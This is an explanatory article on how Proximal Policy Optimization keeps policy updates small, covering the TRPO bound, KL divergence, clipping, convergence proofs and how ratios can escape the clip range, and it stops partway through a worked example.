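# How PPO keeps policy updates small, and how reliably it does so when training conditions change

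## Policy gradients, reused data and the case for small updates

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a neural network to act well through trial, error and numerical reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a simpler alternative to the earlier Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO runs the current network in an environment to gather a batch of experience, takes many gradient steps on that batch, then discards it and gathers another. Taking many steps gets more learning out of each batch, but it also moves the network away from the version that gathered the data, and the data become a worse guide as it moves. PPO therefore needs to keep the total change per batch small. Most of the argument for small updates comes from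 two earlier papers, published in 2002 and 2015.

### Policy, return and advantage

One example is the simulated two-dimensional walking robot that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, using the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its state is 18 numbers that give the positions and velocities of its parts, and its actions are the torques it applies to its joints at every time step. The robot earns reward for forward speed and loses some for effort and for striking the ground hard with its feet.

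The *policy* is the network that gives a probability to each action in each state. (With continuous torques it gives a probability density, but the reasoning is the same.) Sampling actions from these probabilities lets the robot try different strides and find out, for example, whether a longer one earns more reward. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the robot in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. Training aims to maximize the expected return, written J.

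The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Suppose the walker is in mid-stride and its policy gets an average return of 50 from there. If a hard push with the rear leg leads to an average return of 52.5, that push has an advantage of 2.5. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

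Policy gradient methods turn advantages into a direction for changing the network's weights:

gradient estimate = batch average of [ ∇ log π(a|s) × Â(s,a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and Â is the estimated advantage. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled action more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative, so better-than-average actions gain probability and worse ones lose it. The older REINFORCE method uses the raw return in place of the advantage. Lee (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The subtraction can change how noisy the gradient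 estimate is. With raw returns, every action in a successful walk gets credit, including the clumsy ones.

Nobody knows the true advantages, so a second network, the *critic*, predicts the future reward from each state, and the algorithm computes advantages from its predictions. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

δ = reward + γ × (critic's value of the next state) − (critic's value of this state)

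If the critic puts the current state at 50 and the next one at 52, and the step earns a reward of 1, then δ = 1 + 0.99 × 52 − 50 = 2.48. This estimate has little noise, but any error in the critic's predictions carries over into it. Adding up the actual rewards to the end of the walk gives an estimate that depends much less on the critic but is noisier. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed the compromise that PPO normally uses. It sums the one-step estimates from the current step onwards, giving the estimate l steps ahead a weight of (γλ)^l. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step version, and 1 gives the full sum of rewards minus the critic's prediction. They consider bias worse than noise, because more data will average out noise, whereas a biased estimate can lead the algorithm to a poor solution however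 much data it has.

### The PPO loop

One round of PPO goes as follows.

1. Collect a batch. Several copies of the robot run the previous policy for a fixed number of time steps. The program stores each state, action and reward, along with the probability that the policy gave to the action.
2. Compute advantages. With the critic frozen, the program works backwards through the stored steps and attaches an advantage estimate to each.
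3. Run several epochs. An epoch is one pass through the batch. The program splits the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each, for the policy and for the critic, then passes through the same data again.
4. Replace the previous policy with the current one, discard the batch, and go back to collecting.

The "previous policy" is the policy that collected the current batch, and an "update" is all the gradient steps taken on that batch. With a batch of 2,048 time steps, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, one update is 320 gradient steps. The current and previous policies are identical at the first step and may differ a good deal by the last, but the program still uses the advantages it computed before the first step.

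### Why reusing a batch is risky

An advantage estimate depends on the previous policy in two ways. First, the value of a hard push depends on what the robot does afterwards, and the estimate assumes that it keeps using the old gait. Second, the batch contains only states that the old gait reached. If the update teaches the robot to lean forward, it will soon reach leaning postures that the old policy rarely visited, and the batch contains almost no data on how to recover from them. Lee makes the general point that gradient estimates are local to the states that the current policy visits.

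A batch is also a finite sample, so some of its advantages reflect luck. A stumble that happens to carry the walker forward gets a positive advantage, and ten epochs reinforce it ten times. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, describe extra epochs as a way for the agent to overfit to earlier experience. More recent work suggests that sampling error matters even when training does not visibly fail. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace some of PPO's plateaus to sample-based estimates of the loss, which become poor proxies for the true objective as training proceeds.

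These errors are dangerous because a bad update also worsens the data for the next one. A bad gradient step doesn't affect the quality of an image classifier's next batch of photographs, but it may make a walker start falling over after half a second, so that its next batch consists mostly of falls. That batch contains little information about walking. The critic also has to learn the values of a new set of states, so the advantages computed from it are unreliable just when the policy most needs correcting.

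Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient objective often cause "destructively large policy updates". They tested a closely related objective, which accounts for the change in action probabilities but does not limit it, on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million time steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unlimited version averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. The same objective with PPO's clipping, which removes the gain from moving an action's probability too far, averaged 0.82. The negative average is largely due to one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, on which the unlimited version did terribly. That result shows how bad the worst case is, but the average should not be read as typical of all seven tasks.

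### KL divergence

To keep changes small one has to measure them. Distance between network weights is a poor measure, because a tiny change in one weight may transform the robot's behaviour while a large change in another does nothing. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the action probabilities themselves. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

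KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose the walker had only three actions in some state: push, hold and ease off. The previous policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current policy gives them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Then

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.15) = −0.091 + 0.055 + 0.058 ≈ 0.021

If the current policy had instead moved to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence would be about 0.52, about 25 times as large. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the current policy first instead of the previous one gives 0.37 in the second example. For small changes, the two orders give nearly the same value, and in the first example both give 0.021.

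A shift of about this size is ordinary in practice. Schulman and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.02 between the old and new policies on the first PPO update for a simulated one-legged hopper. A policy has a separate action distribution in every state, so a single figure for the whole policy must be either the maximum divergence over states, which the theory uses, or the average, which the algorithms use.

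### The surrogate objective

The theory begins with Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to know when a policy change is guaranteed to be an improvement. The standard method at the time, greedy policy iteration, estimates the value of every action and then switches entirely to the action that looks best in each state. This works if the estimates are perfect, but if the critic's largest error in any state is e, the method guarantees only that the value will not fall by more than 2γe/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that limit is 198 times e. An error of 1% of the whole range of values therefore gives a limit of 198% of the range, which is larger than any fall that could occur.

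Their alternative rests on an exact identity. The return of a new policy equals the return of the old one plus the old policy's advantages, added up (with discounting) along the path that the new policy takes:

J(new) = J(old) + expected discounted sum of A_old, following the new policy

If every action the new policy takes has a positive advantage under the old one, the new policy must be better. But evaluating the sum of these advantages requires states that the new policy visits, which are unavailable until someone runs it.

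So one substitutes the states that the old policy visited. The result is the *surrogate objective*, here called L:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_old(s,a)

where ρ_old(s) is how often, with discounting, the old policy visits state s. A program can estimate the part that matters from a batch, as the average of *probability ratio* × advantage. The probability ratio is the current policy's probability for a sampled action divided by the previous policy's, so an action that has gone from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2. This is the quantity that both TRPO and PPO try to increase.

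At the old policy, L and J have the same value and the same gradient, so a sufficiently small step that raises L also raises J, but the gradient doesn't show how small the step must be. Kakade and Langford derived a step size for their conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy follows the old one most of the time and a greedier one with probability α. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of the greedier policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, and R the largest possible reward. Setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R then guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/8R, on a scale where values run from 0 to R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025, or one action in four thousand, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Improvement is therefore guaranteed but very slow. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can restart from a chosen spread of states, which is easy in a simulator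 but hard with a physical robot.

### The TRPO bound, with numbers

Mixtures of policies are awkward to handle when the policy is a neural network. Schulman and colleagues extended the result in 2015 to any pair of random policies, with KL divergence in place of the mixing probability:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × max KL(old, new), where C = 4 A_max γ / (1 − γ)²

The maximum is over all states, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. If each update maximises the right-hand side, the return never decreases, because the update can always keep the old policy, for which the right-hand side equals J(old).

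One of the two proofs helps explain why the penalty grows with the square of the policy change. In it, the old and new policies run in parallel with the same random numbers, so they choose the same action nearly every time. The surrogate accounts correctly for their first disagreement, because until then both policies have been in states that the old policy visits. It can be wrong only about later disagreements, once the new policy has reached different states. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, and if one has a small probability α, two have a probability on the order of α². Halving the policy change halves the first-order gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter. This is the main argument for small updates, and it doesn't depend on the size of the constant C.

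The constant is another matter. Take γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1:

C = 4 × 1 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600

A KL divergence of 0.01, half the size of the hopper update above, then lowers the bound by 396. A divergence of that size lets at most about 0.07 of the probability in a state move from some actions to others. With advantages between −1 and 1, that raises the expected advantage in the state by at most 0.14, so L can gain at most 14 over an effective horizon of 100 steps. Even with that gain, the bound guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than 382. The exact identity already guarantees that it cannot fall by more than 100, since no advantage is below −1, so the bound adds no information here.

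Under these assumptions, the bound can guarantee improvement only if the maximum divergence stays below roughly 0.000013, even in the most favourable case. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to shifted probability more tightly, halves C, but the resulting penalty of 198 is still more than 100. C is large mainly because the horizon enters it squared. At γ = 0.9, C falls to 360 and the penalty for the same update falls to 3.6, but the largest possible gain also falls, to 1.4.

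The derivation also assumes that the advantages are exact, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores estimation error. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) argue that guarantees for cautious updates require accurate values for every state and action. A neural network critic cannot supply these, so they see the critic, rather than the step size, as the root cause of bad updates. Their method keeps the greedy switch but constrains the critic so that its estimates never exceed the policy's true values. They prove that these estimates never decrease, and versions of the method matched or beat the baselines, including PPO, on classical control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, which are much easier than walking. Their objection to the guarantees seems right, but it does not refute the side-by-side argument, because even a perfect critic of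 the old policy describes only that policy.

### From a penalty to a constraint

TRPO keeps the form of the theory and gives up the constant. Instead of subtracting C times the divergence, it maximises the surrogate subject to a limit:

maximise L(new), subject to average KL(old, new) ≤ δ

The set of policies inside the limit is the *trust region*, where the old policy's data remain a usable guide. Schulman and colleagues preferred a limit to a penalty because the theoretical C produces tiny steps and a smaller coefficient is hard to choose by hand. They used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, which is more than 700 times the largest divergence at which the bound could guarantee any improvement in the example above.

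The average replaces the maximum because limiting the change in every state would require an enormous number of constraints, whereas a program can estimate an average from the batch. However, a policy that changes by a KL of 1 in one state out of a hundred and not at all in the other ninety-nine has an average of 0.01 and satisfies the limit. If that one state is the moment before the walker trips, the average badly understates the change. In the paper's pole-balancing test, the only task small enough for the maximum constraint, policies trained with that constraint learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much like those trained with the average, which is weak evidence for robots with many joints.

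The evidence for having a limit at all is better. In the same experiments, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. A natural gradient method, which differs in using a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit, did well on the two easier problems. But it never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even with the best of the step sizes tried. Each curve averages five runs.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later restored some theoretical support for limiting the average divergence. It derived a worst-case guarantee, in terms of δ, that caps how much worse an update can make the policy but does not ensure that the policy improves. The original bound remains a standard starting point for new methods. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on that bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the model's answers,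 and notes that the bound holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction.

TRPO enforces the limit through a complicated procedure. It approximates the trust region around the old policy, solves for a step inside it, and then shortens the step until the measured divergence is within δ and the surrogate has increased. This procedure also works poorly with networks that use random noise, such as dropout, or that share weights between policy and critic. PPO keeps the surrogate and the old batch but replaces the constrained solve with ordinary gradient steps and simpler safeguards. TRPO's reasons for small updates still apply to PPO, but PPO lacks TRPO's check that each update was small.

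### Two sources of non-stationarity

All of this theory assumes a fixed environment where, for example, the floor's friction and the reward rule are the same before and after the update. Even so, the data a PPO learner sees are non-stationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues named steady improvement despite this as one of the two main challenges for policy gradient methods.

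The learner itself causes some of the change. As the walker improves, it spends less time on the ground and more in mid-stride, so both networks receive different inputs. The critic's targets also change, because the same posture leads to more reward once the robot has learned to walk. Moalla and colleagues point out that PPO's repeated epochs may strengthen the effect by fitting the networks more closely to earlier batches. Smaller updates slow this kind of change directly, because the policy drives it.

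The other source is outside the learner. The floor may become slippery, a motor may weaken, or the designer may change the reward during training. Such a change is called an *environment shift*. A second robot learning in the same arena affects the first in much the same way, because its behaviour keeps changing. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, lists both sources and explains that the agent's own behaviour changes its data even when the environment stays the same.

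A limit on KL divergence does not protect against changes in the environment, because the divergence only compares the current policy with the previous one. If the floor ices over, a walking robot will still fall even if its policy has not changed and the KL is exactly zero. The robot then needs to change its gait quickly, and a tight limit on each update may slow that adaptation. If the floor changed after the robot collected a batch, the advantages in that batch are also out of date because they reflect the old floor, and no restriction on the policy can correct them.

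These safeguards are meant to prevent *policy collapse*, a large fall in performance from which training does not recover. Neither a brief dip after the floor changes nor a plateau counts as a collapse. In the collapses that Moalla and colleagues studied, training did not recover because the network had lost much of its capacity to fit new targets, a problem related to plasticity loss. Usage varies, and *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the term to PPO runs whose scores fall gradually over long training. Those runs used the default settings of a widely used implementation. The estimated KL divergence between the current and previous policy rose during training, so the updates grew larger even though PPO's objective is meant to keep them small. The paper shows only the tasks on which collapse occurred, and the rising divergence could be either a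 symptom or a cause.

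## The clipped surrogate objective, step by step

PPO starts from the surrogate objective, the batch average of probability ratio times advantage, and changes it so that moving an action's probability too far earns nothing more. Write r for the ratio, Â for the estimated advantage and ε for the clip range. Schulman and colleagues define the clipped objective as

L_clip = batch average of min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

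The clip function leaves r unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.1 stays at 1.1, while 1.3 becomes 1.2 and 0.7 becomes 0.8. The min then takes the smaller of the two products, so L_clip never exceeds the plain surrogate.

When the clip replaces a ratio with 1.2, small changes to the network's weights no longer affect the clipped value, so its gradient is zero. If the product using the clipped ratio is the smaller of the two, the sample therefore has no influence on the next gradient step.

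### The four cases

Outside the clip range, the result depends on the sign of the advantage and the direction in which the ratio has moved. With ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller product | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2, clipped | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7, unclipped | active, raises the probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3, unclipped | active, lowers the probability |
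| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8, clipped | zero |

The gradient is zero when the update has already made an action with positive advantage much more likely, or one with negative advantage much less likely. It stays nonzero when the probability has moved in the wrong direction.

Wrong-way moves happen because all the samples share one network. Suppose the walking robot pushed hard in two similar postures, and the push worked in one but caused a stumble in the other. A gradient step that makes the push more likely in the first posture will probably make it more likely in the second too. If the objective used only the clipped product, the gradient would be zero in all four rows of the table, and the stumble sample would no longer help correct the policy once its ratio passed 1.2. Taking the min of the clipped and unclipped products restores the gradient for that sample.

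Each sample therefore has only one effective limit. OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* gives an equivalent formula, in which the term is min(r, 1 + ε) × Â when the advantage is positive and max(r, 1 − ε) × Â when it is negative. With ε = 0.2, the term for a positive advantage cannot rise above 1.2 times that advantage. The term has no lower limit when the advantage is negative, so an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5 contribute −5.

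Because of this asymmetry, the batch average peaks and then falls as the policy moves further in one direction. Terms that increase are eventually clipped and stop raising the average, while terms that decrease keep lowering it. Schulman and colleagues plotted the objective along a line from the old weights to the new ones for the first update on the Hopper task, and the clipped objective was highest at the updated policy.

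### One sample over several epochs

Take the three-action walker, whose previous policy gave a hard push a probability of 0.5, and suppose that one sampled push has an advantage of 2.5. The sample appears in one minibatch per epoch, so it contributes to ten of the 320 gradient steps in the update. Its history might look like this:

| Point in the update | Probability | Ratio | Term in the objective |
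|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| After epoch 1 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 2.65 |
| After epoch 2 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| After epoch 3 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 2.95 |
| After epoch 4 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 3.00 |

The gradient equals Â × r × ∇ log π, so its multiplier grows from 2.5 to nearly 3 as the ratio approaches 1.2, then drops to zero at the boundary. From epoch 5 onwards, the sample has no effect unless other samples bring the probability back below 0.6, in which case its gradient returns at full strength. Meanwhile, the other samples still move the shared weights, and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ratio can drift well outside the clip range.

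Many implementations normalise the advantages, which can change the limit that applies to a sample. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library, subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation before it applies the clip (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). In a minibatch with a mean advantage of 3, the push's advantage of 2.5 becomes negative, so the push is treated as a bad action and its effective limit is 0.8 instead of 1.2. Because the minibatches change from epoch to epoch, a sample with a middling advantage can switch between being treated as good and bad during a single update.

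### The first step is never clipped

Each update starts from the previous policy, so every ratio is 1 at first, the two products inside the min are equal, and the clip does nothing. The first gradient step is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (2022) uses this fact to show that if PPO makes a single pass over an undivided batch, its clipped objective has the same gradient as the objective of A2C, an older method that takes one step per batch.

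The clip therefore cannot make the first step any smaller. If the learning rate is so high that this step doubles the probability of some actions, clipping can only stop those samples from pushing further in the remaining 319 steps. The size of the first step depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and any cap on the size of the gradient. Programmers can also use the starting ratio as a simple test. According to a comment in the Stable-Baselines3 code, the ratio should be one at the first iteration. Any other value means that the stored and recomputed probabilities disagree.

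### The clip fraction

Most PPO programs log a *clip fraction*, the share of samples whose ratio lies outside the clip range. Stable-Baselines3 computes the fraction of samples with |r − 1| > ε in each minibatch and averages it over all minibatches and epochs of the update. A value near zero means the clip rarely takes effect, either because the gradient steps are small or because there are few of them per batch.

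The clip fraction is easy to misread. It includes samples whose ratios have moved the wrong way, which still have active gradients, so it overstates how much of the batch the clip has removed from the gradient. It counts a ratio of 1.21 the same as a ratio of 5. The logged value is also an average that includes the first gradient step, when the fraction is always zero. If the fraction climbs steadily from 0 to 0.3 during an update, the logged value is 0.15. Because the program measures the ratios before each gradient step, the average excludes the change caused by the last step.

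In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) counted the two groups separately. The share of samples with zero gradient grew with task difficulty and exceeded half the minibatch on Humanoid, a simulated human figure. On that task, much of the data in each later pass had no effect on the policy.

### The original comparison

Clipping became the default after Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven tasks in 2017. They tested three clip ranges, two kinds of KL penalty, and the surrogate objective with no limit, which did worse than a random policy. Each score below is an average over 21 runs of a million time steps, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

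| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four coefficients | 0.72 |

The penalty versions reduce the surrogate objective by a multiple of the KL divergence, and the adaptive version adjusts that multiple between updates. All seven penalty settings scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

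The result shows that some limit is much better than none at the learning rate and number of epochs used for every version. It is weaker evidence that clipping beats a penalty. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.12, more than the 0.08 gap between the best clipping and best penalty scores, and at 0.3 clipping scores below several of the penalties. The table gives no measure of spread, and three seeds per task are few. Clipping the logarithm of the ratio did no better than clipping the ratio itself.

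This kind of test also leaves out most of what can go wrong over a long or changing run. A million time steps in batches of 2,048 amount to about 488 updates, so the slow declines that *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* found over long training had little time to appear. The score covers only the last 100 episodes, so it would not reflect an earlier drop from which the policy had recovered. Because the physics and rewards stayed the same throughout, the comparison cannot show whether clipping helps or hinders a policy that has to adapt to an environment shift.

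### The clip as a KL term with its own coefficient for each sample

Researchers long compared clipping and KL penalties as rival methods. Colletti and Holzinger showed that the clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as a KL-type objective in which every sample has its own coefficient β:

L_KL = batch average of [ r × Â + β × log π(a|s) ]

The second term comes from the KL divergence between the previous and current policies, which is the average of log π_old − log π over actions drawn from the previous policy. Only log π changes during an update, so subtracting β times the divergence is the same as adding β × log π for the sampled actions, apart from a constant.

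The derivation takes three steps.

1. Since r is π divided by a fixed number, ∇r = r × ∇ log π, and so ∇ log π = ∇r / r.
2. With β held constant during differentiation, one sample's gradient in L_KL is ∇r × (Â + β/r).
3. The same sample's gradient in L_clip is ∇r × Â when it is active and zero otherwise. The two match if β = 0 for active samples and β = −r × Â for the rest, because Â + β/r is then zero.

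The identity holds at every gradient step, except when a ratio lies exactly on the boundary. It shows that the clip takes effect abruptly. For an advantage of +1, β is 0 at a ratio of 1.19 and −1.21 at a ratio of 1.21. For an advantage of −1, β jumps from 0 to about +0.8 as the ratio falls below 0.8.

This is a KL penalty only in a loose sense, because its coefficient is negative when the advantage is positive, whereas a normal penalty has a positive coefficient for every sample. The identity is also not very surprising, since a coefficient chosen freely for each sample can cancel any gradient. It is useful because it shows precisely how the two methods differ. An ordinary KL penalty applies one β to the whole batch, while clipping applies a coefficient of zero to most samples and one that cancels the gradient to the others. Colletti and Holzinger suggest replacing the jump between these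 values with a gradual ramp, but they leave testing such variants to later work.

They checked the identity on five MuJoCo tasks with five seeds and a million steps each. Clipping and the per-sample version had identical average returns on every task and the same spread between seeds. Two programs with the same gradients should produce the same results, so the match confirms the algebra and the code. The comparison with ordinary penalties is more informative. The table gives the mean return over the last tenth of training, with the standard deviation across seeds.

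| Task | Clipping, ε = 0.2 | Fixed KL penalty | Adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1955 ± 312 | 2111 ± 1066 | 2207 ± 1117 |
| Hopper | 2598 ± 278 | 2616 ± 208 | 2236 ± 365 |
| Walker2d | 3717 ± 425 | 3995 ± 402 | 3639 ± 374 |
| Ant | 2193 ± 361 | 16 ± 16 | 159 ± 86 |
| Humanoid | 660 ± 70 | 342 ± 31 | 553 ± 22 |

On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which were also in the 2017 comparison, the fixed penalty does slightly better here than clipping, though the differences are well within the spread. Clipping is clearly better only on Ant, a four-legged robot, and on Humanoid. Colletti and Holzinger explain this by saying that a single β strong enough to restrain a few extreme samples also restrains the many that don't need it. That is plausible, but they chose the penalty settings from trials on HalfCheetah, Hopper and a pole-balancing task, so some of the gap on the two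 harder robots may arise because the penalty wasn't tuned for them.

### What the convergence proofs establish

Other papers study whether PPO with clipping reaches a good policy if training continues long enough. The strongest conclusion is global optimality, meaning that the return approaches that of the best possible policy. A weaker one is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of the return is zero. The policy at such a point may be the best only among similar policies, or not even among those.

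Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, gave the first global proof for a variant of PPO with clipping. They used the fact that the clipped objective has the same gradient, with the sign reversed, as a standard loss for training classifiers, the hinge loss:

|Â| × max( 0, ε − sign(Â) × (r − 1) )

The sign of the advantage acts as the correct label, and r − 1 is the classifier's prediction. When r − 1 has the same sign as the advantage and a magnitude of at least ε, the loss and its gradient are zero. With ε = 0.2, an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3 give a loss of max(0, 0.2 − 0.3) = 0. An advantage of −1 and the same ratio give a loss of 0.5 and a nonzero gradient, as in the table of four cases.

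Unlike ordinary PPO, their algorithm first improves the action probabilities directly, without a network, and then trains a network to reproduce them. The bound on the gap between the best policy found in T updates and the optimal one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many updates halve it. The proof requires a finite set of actions, very wide two-layer networks that can represent the value of every policy, and data in which the states that the optimal policy visits are never too rare. The clip range ε determines how many of the inner steps take effect and changes the bound only by a constant factor. A separate step size determines how far each inner step goes and sets the rate of convergence.

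*On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) analyses a version closer to the usual algorithm, with several gradient steps per batch and a general smooth policy. It proves convergence to a stationary point, up to an error that depends on the bias in the sampling and the advantage estimates. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and a learning rate that shrinks towards zero at a suitable pace. The default learning rate in Stable-Baselines3 is a constant 0.0003, which does not meet that condition.

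Neither proof covers the way PPO shuffles a batch and passes through it again. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) address this in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. They set aside the connection with TRPO and treat PPO as a policy gradient method with extra, slightly biased steps. The first step on each batch follows the true policy gradient. They prove that the bias of each later step is at most a constant R times the distance the weights have moved since the batch was collected.

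The trade-off is clearest in their simplified version, where all the gradients are exact. With C batches, K steps per batch, learning rate η and an initial shortfall Δ from the best return,

smallest |∇J|² ≤ 2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

where G is another constant. With K = 1 the second term vanishes, leaving the usual bound for gradient ascent. With K = 10 the first term is ten times smaller, but the second becomes 28.5 × η²R²G². Since that term contains the square of η, reusing the data pays when the learning rate is low. This supports the common practice of taking many small steps per batch, although Döring and colleagues describe all their constants as huge and offer the bound as a guide to structure only.

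Their full theorem covers shuffled minibatches and includes error terms for the finite batch and the imperfect critic, which more updates do not remove. The theorem also includes an error term from clipping, which grows as the clip range shrinks because discarding gradients takes the average step further from the true policy gradient. Their version of PPO discards the gradient of every sample outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage, so it lacks the correction that the min provides in ordinary PPO.

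*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves global convergence for a simple class of policies when the objective includes a KL term. With high probability, that term keeps the ratios so close to 1 that the clip never acts, and the guarantee for the algorithm without clipping therefore also applies to the clipped version. Together, the proofs give good reason to think that clipping is compatible with convergence, but they do not show that clipping makes PPO safe.

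They also all assume that the environment does not change. Huang, Jin and Döring and their colleagues each use a single set of dynamics and rewards. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose proof adds a limit on KL divergence, states that the reward mechanism stays fixed during training. If the floor ices over halfway through training, the policy's earlier progress was towards a stationary point of a return that no longer applies. The shrinking learning rate in Jin and colleagues' proof would then be a handicap, since a policy that has almost stopped changing can hardly learn a new gait.

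## Why clipping does not bound the policy change

Clipping can stop a sample from pushing the policy further, but it cannot move the policy back. A clipped sample's term in the objective has zero gradient, so if something else changes the network's weights, the term does nothing to keep the sample's ratio from rising from 1.21 to 5.

The min in the objective corrects actions whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that PPO without the min failed on every simulated robot task tested. But the min does not correct actions whose probability has moved too far in the right direction.

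### Three routes past the boundary

The simplest way for a ratio to leave the clip range is through one large gradient step. Clipping takes effect only after a ratio has crossed the boundary, so it cannot shorten the step that crosses it. A hard push with a ratio of 1.18 still has its full gradient, and the next step may take it to 1.21 or to 1.7, depending on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. Clipping never affects the first step of an update. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the policy can in principle move arbitrarily far in this way. They suspect that this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to its learning rate.

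Momentum can also keep moving the ratio after it passes the clipping limit. Adam, the optimiser in most PPO programs, follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. With the usual setting, the average keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step and adds 0.1 of the new gradient. A gradient therefore contributes 0.1 of its total effect to the current step, 0.09 to the next, 0.081 to the one after, and so on. Nine-tenths of the effect comes after the step that computed the gradient, and if the ratio crosses 1.2 in the meantime, clipping cannot cancel what remains. These figures leave out Adam's rescaling of its steps, which causes separate trouble when gradients suddenly grow.

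The remaining way a ratio can move further past the clipping limit is through the weights that all samples share. If hard pushes worked well in several similar postures, updates from the samples whose ratios are still below 1.2 will keep making hard pushes more likely in all of those postures, which will also raise the ratios of samples that have already lost their gradients.

### The gradient-alignment theorem

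Wang and colleagues state exactly when this happens. Take a sample that clipping has already removed from the gradient, with ratio r and advantage Â, and let the next step follow the gradient of the whole clipped objective. If

( ∇L_clip · ∇r ) × Â > 0

then, for any sufficiently small step,

|r_after − 1| > |r_before − 1| ≥ ε

The dot product is positive when the two directions in weight space point partly the same way. A small step of size β along ∇L_clip changes r by about β × (∇L_clip · ∇r), and the condition gives that change the same sign as the advantage. The step therefore raises the ratio of a good action even if it is already above 1.2, and lowers the ratio of a bad action even if it is already below 0.8.

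Suppose a network has two weights, and a clipped sample has an advantage of 1, a ratio r of 1.25 and ∇r = (2, 1). The clipped sample contributes no gradient, so the update comes entirely from the rest of the batch. If that gradient is (0.5, −0.2), its dot product with ∇r is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A step of size 0.05 then raises the clipped sample's ratio by about 0.04, to 1.29.

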